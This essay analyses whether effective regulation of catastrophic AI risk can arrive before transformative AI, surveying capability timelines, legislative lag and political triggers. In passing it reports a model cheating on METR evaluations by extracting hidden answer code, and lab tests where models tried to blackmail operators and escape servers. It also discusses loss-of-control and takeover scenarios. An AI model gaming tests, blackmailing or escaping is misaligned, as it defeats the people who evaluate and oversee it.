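# Whether regulation of catastrophic AI risk can arrive before transformative AI, and how the timing is estimated

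## What it means for regulation to arrive in time

Regulation of catastrophic AI risk consists of binding rules meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from killing people on a mass scale or escaping human control. Governments have begun to write such rules while companies keep building more capable systems, and the worry is that the rules will come too late. Whether they arrive in time depends on two uncertain dates. The regulation date, *R*, is the date effective regulation begins, meaning binding rules that are in force, enforced, and able to lower the probability of a catastrophe. The capability date, *C*, is the date AI reaches the capability that the rules were supposed to precede. The quantity to estimate is P(*R* < *C*), the probability that effective regulation begins before AI reaches that capability.

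Two people can agree on every fact about AI and politics and still give very different odds that regulation will arrive in time, because they may mean different things by "regulation will arrive" and "in time." Regulation could arrive when a president signs a law or when a regulator first fines somebody. The deadline could be the arrival of a model that helps a novice grow a pathogen or the transformation of the world economy.

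### Which risks count

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. The catastrophic risks in the debate about timing come mostly from the first two groups. They include mass-casualty misuse, such as using AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it. Biased hiring software and fraudulent images also do real damage, but a law that deals only with those does not change *R*.

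The distinction matters because ordinary product regulation can usually come late and still work. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article that looks back over some forty years of environmental and safety rules, describes how this usually happens. Manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before governments made anyone clean them up. Advocates of control often lose at first, but then the damage grows, engineers show that the remedy is affordable, and governments adopt the rules. According to the article, this counts as a success only if natural systems can withstand the delay without a sudden or irreversible collapse. An engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI would not meet that condition.

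The article counts civil aviation and, more controversially, nuclear power as dangerous technologies that have been regulated well. Engineers could build redundant layers of safety, the risk was concentrated in a fairly small number of facilities with competent operators, and nearly everyone accepted that it needed controlling. Operators also learned about large failures from small ones. AI regulators have less to work with, because mature safety-critical industries can often require a system to meet a numerical reliability threshold, while Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. So a parliament cannot simply copy aviation's rules, and a rule on AI may be in force for some time before anyone knows whether it works.

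### The regulation date

The date of regulation could be when a legislator introduces the bill, when the head of government or state signs it, when its duties come into force, when an authority first enforces them, or when the risk measurably falls.

The introduction of a bill is the weakest of these, since most people would not call a proposal regulation. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), an article about robots that run on general AI models, measures lag as the delay between a verified signal of change and a "substantive" response. A response qualifies if it changes an enforceable duty, starts an official review by a regulator or competition authority, releases money set aside for adjustment, or gets practical help to the people affected. A government that has only made statements or held early consultations is still lagging. This standard is too low for catastrophic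 risk, because a formal review can run for years without requiring a developer to do anything.

The date a law is signed is easy to identify and is the one newspapers report, but developers may not have any legal duties yet. The date those duties take effect is a better marker of when regulation arrives, although some firms may comply earlier and others may not comply at all. The first enforcement action shows that an authority has the staff and the will to act, but it would never happen if every company obeyed the law.

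People want regulation to have a measurable effect on risk, but this is the hardest outcome to observe because it requires knowing how large the risk would have been without the law. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues discussed the European Union's AI Act, South Korea's framework law on AI and California's SB 53, which requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents. They judged it too early to assess in detail how these requirements would affect companies' practices or actual risk. They also reported a lack of evidence on how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging risks. A law could therefore lower the risk for years without anyone being able to prove it. The definition of effective regulation used for *R* requires rules that people enforce and that can plausibly lower the risk, but it doesn't require proof that they do.

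The first three events come in a fixed order, so for any given capability date, a bill is at least as likely to appear in time as it is to be signed in time, and at least as likely to be signed in time as its duties are to apply in time. A forecast of "AI regulation before 2030" therefore means little unless the forecaster says which event it refers to.

### The capability date

The earliest candidate for the deadline is the date when a model first has a dangerous capability. AI companies define such capabilities in their safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do if a model turns out to be able to cause serious harm. A typical threshold is the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating and deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings,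 or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed. These developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. The date remains uncertain, because a developer who cannot rule out a capability has not shown that the model has it, and the threshold may have been crossed without anyone noticing.

Automated AI research comes next. This is the point at which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems. Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft all list it among the risks their frameworks cover. It does less direct harm than a weapon, but it matters for timing because it could speed up everything after it. Bengio and colleagues give it as their example of how progress before 2030 might accelerate dramatically. A government that planned its law around the old pace would then have less time than it thought.

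The bar for transformative AI is much higher. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser explains that the grant-making foundation meant AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He found that readers kept underestimating how large a change this was. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death or either world war. The change need only be more or less locked in by the forecast date, and it could take years more to complete. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares several definitions of the term, finds this one more specific than some others but still hard to apply. AI that outperforms people in a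 wide array of jobs might qualify, but it is far from obvious what it would take for such an advance to cause change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

The last candidate is the point of no return. Kokotajlo defines it in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* as the day on which the people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. This might come years before AI holds any visible power. In one of his three examples, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe, rival developers are about to build their own, and there is no time left to persuade them. In another, persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government will take the danger seriously. In the third, which bears most directly on regulation, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political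 opposition to slowing them down has become too strong to overcome.

If *C* is the point of no return, asking whether effective regulation comes before *C* amounts to asking whether it comes at all. Rules that start later can no longer lower the risk by much, so they hardly count as effective under the definition above. Kokotajlo adds that influence may decline over several years rather than disappear in a day. In that case, late rules would be less useful than early ones but still of some use, which a single cut-off date doesn't capture.

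Whether the EU's AI Act arrived in time depends on which regulation date is compared with which capability date. The Act entered into force in 2024, and in 2025 developers first warned that they could not rule out their models giving novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The Act preceded that warning if the regulation date is its entry into force, but came too late if the date is when it has a measurable effect on risk, since in February 2026 nobody could yet say whether it had one. Other possible regulation dates fall between these two. The amended Act applies generally from 2 August 2026, as Liu sets out, but the core duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

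### Why law tends to run late

Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), a chapter in Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's edited volume *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem* (2011), Gary Marchant argues that technology is accelerating while the law is if anything slowing down, with legislation "often gridlocked" and regulation "frequently ossified". This leaves some problems governed by obsolete rules and others without any meaningful rules.

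Marchant gives an example from US air pollution law. Congress tied the duties of areas with polluted air to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for changes to it, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. Once the agency did so, enforcing the original duties would have been absurd. A law can therefore be passed early and still fail to achieve its purpose because it relies on what was known when it was drafted.

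AI already has a similar case in some rules that use the amount of computing power spent on training a model to decide which developers owe safety duties. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it works on an answer, which a training threshold does not count. Bengio and colleagues use this example to illustrate a broader mismatch between the best AI systems, which improve significantly from month to month, and major legislation, which "typically takes years to draft, negotiate, and implement".

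That sentence compares speeds, but speeds alone do not determine which date comes first. A slow legislature that starts early can finish before a fast-moving technology that still has a long way to go. Estimating P(*R* < *C*) from the pacing problem also requires knowing when law-making starts and how far off the capability is.

The British scholar David Collingridge gave one reason why regulation tends to start late. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them (restated in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). These conditions seldom hold at the same time. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote (reprinted in Edge, 2012, *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful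 Explanation?*). By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908 anyone could have altered its design, but nobody could have foreseen what it would do to the air. By the time people knew, other technologies had developed around the car, so changing it meant changing many of them too.

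Collingridge thought some control was still possible. He advised people to keep several technical options open and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake shows up quickly and costs little to undo. Croy objects that this advice needs the foresight Collingridge had ruled out. Being able to correct course costs money, and nobody can judge how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. Croy thinks that for most technologies, our knowledge of the effects falls somewhere between ignorance and hindsight. The effects of an electric car in 1990, for example, were much easier to predict than those of a petrol car in 1908. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes the related point that a new technology may carry an old and well-understood risk.

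Both replies apply to AI, but they help more with some risks than others. Legislators can reason beforehand about a new model that helps someone make a pathogen, because the way pathogens kill is familiar. Loss of control has no such history, so the lack of early knowledge is a bigger problem there. The late stage may also be worse for AI than in Collingridge's account. Slow, costly regulation did eventually make cars cleaner, but after a point of no return with AI, it would be too late for regulation to work. People disagree about how a government should act under that uncertainty.

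### The chain from trigger to working rules

For the estimate, the regulation date breaks into three stretches of time:

*R* = *T* + *L* + *I*

*T* is the time until the trigger, the event or change of opinion after which a government is willing to adopt strong rules. The trigger may be a warning shot, an incident that reveals a danger without causing the full catastrophe, or something slower, such as a shift among voters. *T* also includes any months officials then spend drafting the rules. *L* is the legislative lag, from the formal proposal of a rule to its enactment. *I* is the implementation lag, from enactment to enforcement that changes what developers do. Regulation arrives in time if *T* + *L* + *I* is less than the time left until *C*.

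The sum is a simplification. A bill may already be before a parliament when the trigger comes, so that part of *L* has already passed. Where national rules are not enough, an international agreement adds further delay. But the formula separates the sources of delay and shows that faster law-making can only help so much. If the trigger comes after the capability date, the rules will be late however quickly parliament acts. If it comes before, they are in time only when the interval between trigger and capability is longer than *L* + *I*.

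## When the relevant capabilities are expected

Forecasters have four main ways of estimating when the relevant capabilities will arrive. They extend a measured trend in what AI systems can do, survey experts, pool volunteers' predictions on a forecasting platform, or build a mathematical model of AI speeding up its own development. Estimates made in 2026 range from 2027 to 2050, partly because the forecasters have different capabilities in mind.

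### Extrapolating time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the most widely used trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays software engineers and other specialists to do most of the tasks and times them. Its researchers then run the model on each task six times, fit a curve relating the chance of success to the human task length, and find where the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is found the same way and is shorter. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for two hours.

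The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. Turning either figure into a date takes one line of arithmetic, where *d* is the doubling time:

date = start + *d* × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

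Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in early 2026, which is used here as the current horizon. The target horizon depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is about the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In that update, Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon this requires from three years to one. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 500 times the current horizon, so reaching it would take about nine doublings.

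| Target (80% horizon) | Doublings from 4 hours | Date if each takes 4 months | Date if each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 5.4 | End of 2027 | Spring 2029 |
| One working year | 9.0 | Early 2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Three working years | 10.6 | Autumn 2029 | Spring 2032 |

For the one-year target, the choice between four and seven months moves the date by more than two years. The calculation also assumes a constant pace, but some forecasters expect it to speed up and others expect it to slow. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and argues that it will probably slow in 2026 or 2027. On this account, developers sped up growth by spending more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, and they cannot keep raising that spending so quickly once it uses much of their computing budget.

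Other forecasters think each doubling will come more easily than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing the parameter for this effect in the AI Futures Project's model could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

### Why METR distrusts horizons above 16 hours

When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) says the tasks behind the original trend ranged from one second to 16 hours, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that most took people eight hours or less. If a model completes nearly every task in the suite, its success rate would fall to half only on tasks longer than any in the suite. METR then has to infer that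 length from a few failures, and one failure more or less can change the estimate a great deal.

Longer tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding task design.

Models have also started to cheat on tests. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

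In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The update included much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

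The original tasks are also tidier than real work, because each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In the company's records of its own research, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The 50% horizon for this work was therefore around two or three hours in October, months after models had reached the limit of what METR's earlier suite could measure.

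Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on such work is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Going from 16 minutes in October 2026 to one working year would take almost 13 doublings, which would be complete in early 2031 at the faster pace and spring 2034 at the slower. Naam thinks even the slower pace is too fast, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend.

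The two kinds of task length are not quite comparable, though. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If they gave agents harder tasks, the success rates understate the progress. The internal data are a good reason to doubt that a 16-hour benchmark horizon means 16 hours of real research, but a few months of data cannot establish the long-run doubling time.

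### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Surveys rest on the assumption that people who know the field can weigh factors that a trend line leaves out, such as the supply of chips or the messiness of most jobs. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The paper defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) expected it in 2047.

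Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members would agree by then that AGI exists. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 40% chance by 2050, so the experts' median without that assumption is later than 2050. The panel answered in April and May, before most of the year's evidence on AI-assisted research had appeared.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They gave even odds that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but even odds that every occupation would become fully automatable only by 2116. Machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job too, so most of the 69-year gap must come from the wording.

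On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, volunteers post probabilities and revise them as news comes in. Pooling many forecasts should cancel some individual errors, and scoring rewards accuracy, but on a question about AGI, feedback comes only when the question resolves. In July 2026 the platform's forecast for "weakly general AI", a single system that passes a set of tests including a form of Turing test and an old video game, was August 2028. The forecast for the "first general AI system", which must pass a harder Turing test and assemble a model car, was October 2032.

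### Modelling automated AI research

The fourth method tries to model a feedback loop that the others treat loosely or leave out. If AI does part of AI research, the next AI system arrives sooner and can do a larger part. The AI Futures Project has built the best-known model of this process, with two milestones after the automated coder. The first is the superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

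The model originally used time horizons to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved most of the weight away from time horizons (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*), because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. On those estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

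The starting value for the speed-up is uncertain. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 4, while a METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives a date of spring 2030.

In November, METR reported on 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. The company's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate, since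 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned less than a 4% chance to an effect that large by November.

They reran the model, keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, and got a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the authors now expect that milestone in 2027, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. These forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development.

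METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) moved these dates by a year or more, but outsiders cannot check much of it. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The acceleration is also much less visible outside Anthropic. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in Epoch AI's own estimate for the period since late 2024.

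Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR partly disagrees, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds evidence of acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and warns that AI progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

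The blogger TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the November revision but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. That estimate seems a fairer reading of the evidence, because METR's findings make it hard to deny that the feedback has begun but are much weaker evidence of how strong it will be a year from now.

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

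The expected date of transformative AI depends on whether the term refers to what AI can do or to its effect on the economy. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He expects a median of ten more years before AI actually does half of them, because firms have to adopt it and regulators have to allow it. His forecast is therefore 2034 under the first definition and the mid-2040s under the second.

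| Forecast | Capability | Date or odds |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
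| METR, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system", including robotics | October 2032 |
| Astral Codex Ten | Able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |

The two Metaculus dates are four years apart, but largely the same crowd produced both, so the different definitions probably account for nearly all of that gap. Kokotajlo and Lifland were two years apart in April while using the same definition, so their gap reflects a real disagreement. The AI Futures Project says the biggest source of that disagreement outside the model's parameters is a "pure vibes-level difference" about how far coding agents are from replacing engineers.

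Different definitions explain little of the widest gap in the table, between 2027 or 2028 and 2050. The AI Futures Project forecasts an AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, which is a higher bar than beating 90th-percentile professionals. Its date should therefore be later, but it is about two decades earlier. Some of the difference may come from timing, because the institute's panel answered half a year before METR's report, and some from the panel's question, which was about whether most members would agree that AGI exists. The rest comes from a dispute about whether AI's contribution to research will keep compounding or run into limits, such as scarce computing power and work whose quality nobody can check quickly.

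Individual forecasts are also unstable. In 2018, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of AGI was about 2070, and at the end of 2022 it was 2027, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. A government that plans around one date should therefore expect that date to change while its legislation is still being considered.

### The length of the takeoff period

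The takeoff period runs from the automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI. It matters for regulation because governments might not be alarmed until the automated coder arrives. If so, the time to pass a law and make it work, *L* + *I*, has to be shorter than the takeoff period.

The August version of the AI Futures Project's model made very short takeoffs less likely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the group had overlooked that a company must retrain a model before it benefits from a better training method. Halstead also set a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for unforeseen delays. Other adjustments shorten takeoffs. The model leaves out AI that designs and builds better chips, and Halstead thinks that including it would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely. Kokotajlo and Lifland differ here mainly over how quickly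 AI will acquire research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

The November forecasts allow for a takeoff of only a few months, since they put substantial odds on a superhuman AI researcher and top-expert-dominating AI both arriving before 2028. Alexander's estimate is much wider for a similar stretch, from AI that can do most knowledge work to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. His median is four years, with a 25% chance of less than one year and a 25% chance of more than ten. A four-year takeoff would leave time for ordinary legislation, but if takeoff lasted six months, a bill would already have to be before parliament when it started.

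TheZvi reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, warned in November that AI could take over within six to 12 months. TheZvi himself thinks humanity is unlikely to pass the point of no return during 2027, but considers it a realistic possibility.

### Dangerous capabilities that come first

Transformative AI needs broad competence and, on some definitions, wide use, while a serious attack may need only one skill. AI capabilities are uneven (researchers call them "jagged"), so a model can become dangerous in one field while it still fails at routine work in others.

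On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. The 2025 version of that framework reserved the level for abilities such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Two months later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and five other models on real work tasks at Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

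Dangerous capabilities are arriving more gradually for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic has one threshold, CB-1, for help with known weapons and another, CB-2, for help with novel ones, which could do far more damage. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. By June, it was therefore too late for a law to precede any serious AI help with such weapons, though there was still time for one aimed at novel weapons.

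Anthropic also has an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed that threshold, though it agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration in AI development. The Random Archivist's *2027*, a personal newsletter and so a weak source, reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement in November.

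All of these are judgements by the developers or by evaluators who depend on the developers for access. A company can only announce a capability after its model has it, so if *C* is the date of the first dangerous cyber capability, *C* was on or before 1 September 2026. Any rule on that risk that nobody was enforcing by then is late.

A rule that is late in this sense can still be useful. OpenAI restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. The danger grows when a less careful developer reaches the same level, or when someone releases a comparable model for anyone to download and modify. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites an analysis that puts the best Chinese models about four months behind the leading American ones, though its authors suspect that the true gap is larger. Rules that require every developer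 to keep such safeguards could still arrive before the capability spreads, but on that estimate they would have to arrive within months.

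## What moves governments to act

Estimates of when strong AI regulation will arrive assume that political will has to change first, because strong rules are expensive. A law that lets an official stop a training run takes revenue from companies and may slow the economy, so legislators usually don't pass one without a pressing reason. Weaker rules can pass without a triggering event. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and no AI disaster had prompted it.

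An incident is the trigger people discuss most, but governments might also respond to a plainly dangerous model, an election, warnings from insiders or a slow change in public opinion. The United States had some of each between June and December 2026, so that period is a useful test.

### The risk awareness moment

Oliver Guest, an AI governance researcher, coined the term "risk awareness moment" for the point after which concern about extreme AI risk makes extreme measures possible, though not inevitable. *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and CHARTS*, a forecasting report that builds on his work, focuses on this concern among policy elites in the United States and China. (CHARTS is a proposed international agreement on AI safety.) The report suggests that a moment could come within two or three years if more policymakers learn about existential risk, warning shots occur and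 AI capabilities leap forward. The moment might not come if AI safety becomes a partisan issue in the United States, or if policymakers decide that AI's benefits outweigh a risk of extinction.

A risk awareness moment is hard to recognise because it is defined by what is possible. If a government bans the largest training runs, its moment has obviously come. If it doesn't, either the moment has not come, or it has and politicians chose to do something else. The forecasting report estimated a 44% chance that the United States was already past its moment.

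A politician who gives up donations or investment in order to act probably means it, so such acts are a better sign than speeches or hearings, though they still need checking. Greg Abbott, then governor of Texas, had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. A campaign group then found that the state was still issuing some, Miranda Nazzaro and Rachel Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

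### Does alarm grow with capability?

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, argues that society will react more strongly as AI becomes more powerful. He criticises many stories about AI catastrophe for what he calls the assumption of an inattentive humanity. In one of them, by Marius Hobbhahn, somebody uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Barnett agrees with Stefan Schubert's reply that people understand oil spills and don't usually expect one to lead to many more, but would be much more frightened by harm from a new and poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year.

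Barnett cited events from 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain held an international summit, Congress held a hearing on AI risk, and leading scientists signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. AI had barely affected the economy by then, so he expected governments to do much more once it did. He also argued that people often plan ahead and listen to experts, that they naturally don't want AI to kill everyone, and that capabilities would grow noticeably over years, leaving time to study failures and adapt the rules. He gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception by the most powerful models.

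Barnett's first example is weaker now, because Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, when AI was considerably more capable than when Biden signed it. Concern may well grow as AI becomes more capable, but a new government can still undo the rules that concern produced. Even if Barnett is right about how society will respond, the rules could come too late, since the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher eight years before his 2035 deadline.

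Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, argues that no event will make it generally accepted that the time to act has come. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10%. Yudkowsky thinks people look around to see whether others are worried, see calm faces, and stay put for fear of looking foolish.

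A fire alarm solves this problem, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. Yudkowsky thinks that AI will produce many warning signs but none that works like a fire alarm, because people will always be able to argue about what a given sign means.

Yudkowsky thinks experts cannot settle the argument because they often don't know how close they are to a breakthrough. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, two years before he helped build the first aeroplane. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. At a conference where most of a panel of eminent AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing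 they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered.

Yudkowsky was writing about when researchers should start work on safety, and his argument is weaker when applied to governments. A government can regulate AI in response to ordinary harm, even if it doesn't believe that AGI is near. Barnett also objects that Yudkowsky used to picture a small team building a self-improving AI in a basement, with no large effects on the world until the last moment. That picture now looks wrong, but the smoke experiment doesn't depend on it, because the students could see the smoke.

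The two views differ on how long AI will be visibly dangerous while people can still control it. Barnett's argument depends on this period lasting years. It may, since chatbots were already worrying people in 2023. But if most of the alarm comes only when AI starts to automate its own development, a short takeoff would leave governments hardly any time to act.

A later version of the pessimistic view is that warnings have already come and people have ignored them. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, some people argued around 2010 that the world would take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. In laboratory tests, models have since tried to blackmail their operators and escape from their servers, and the response was "a collective shrug". The website concedes that these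 signs appeared in the least worrying way possible, so the response to them is weak evidence of how people would respond to an attack outside a laboratory. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a forum post, expresses doubt about the response to such an attack too. Its author had once assumed that a warning shot would make politicians take the risk seriously and legislate in time.

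### A disaster as the best case

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says the head of one AI company told him governments won't step in "until there's a Chernobyl-scale disaster". In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell adds that the executive considers such a disaster the best case, because the alternative is that governments never step in. Russell had already raised the idea in February 2026, according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*.

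In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Nils Gilman recounts a conversation in which Russell described the kind of disaster he had in mind. A cyberattack might take down a national power grid or freeze a country's financial system for weeks, and people who depend on hospitals and deliveries of medicine would die. An engineered pathogen is another possibility. Russell estimated that the Chernobyl nuclear accident killed around 4,000 people and cost roughly a trillion dollars in today's money.

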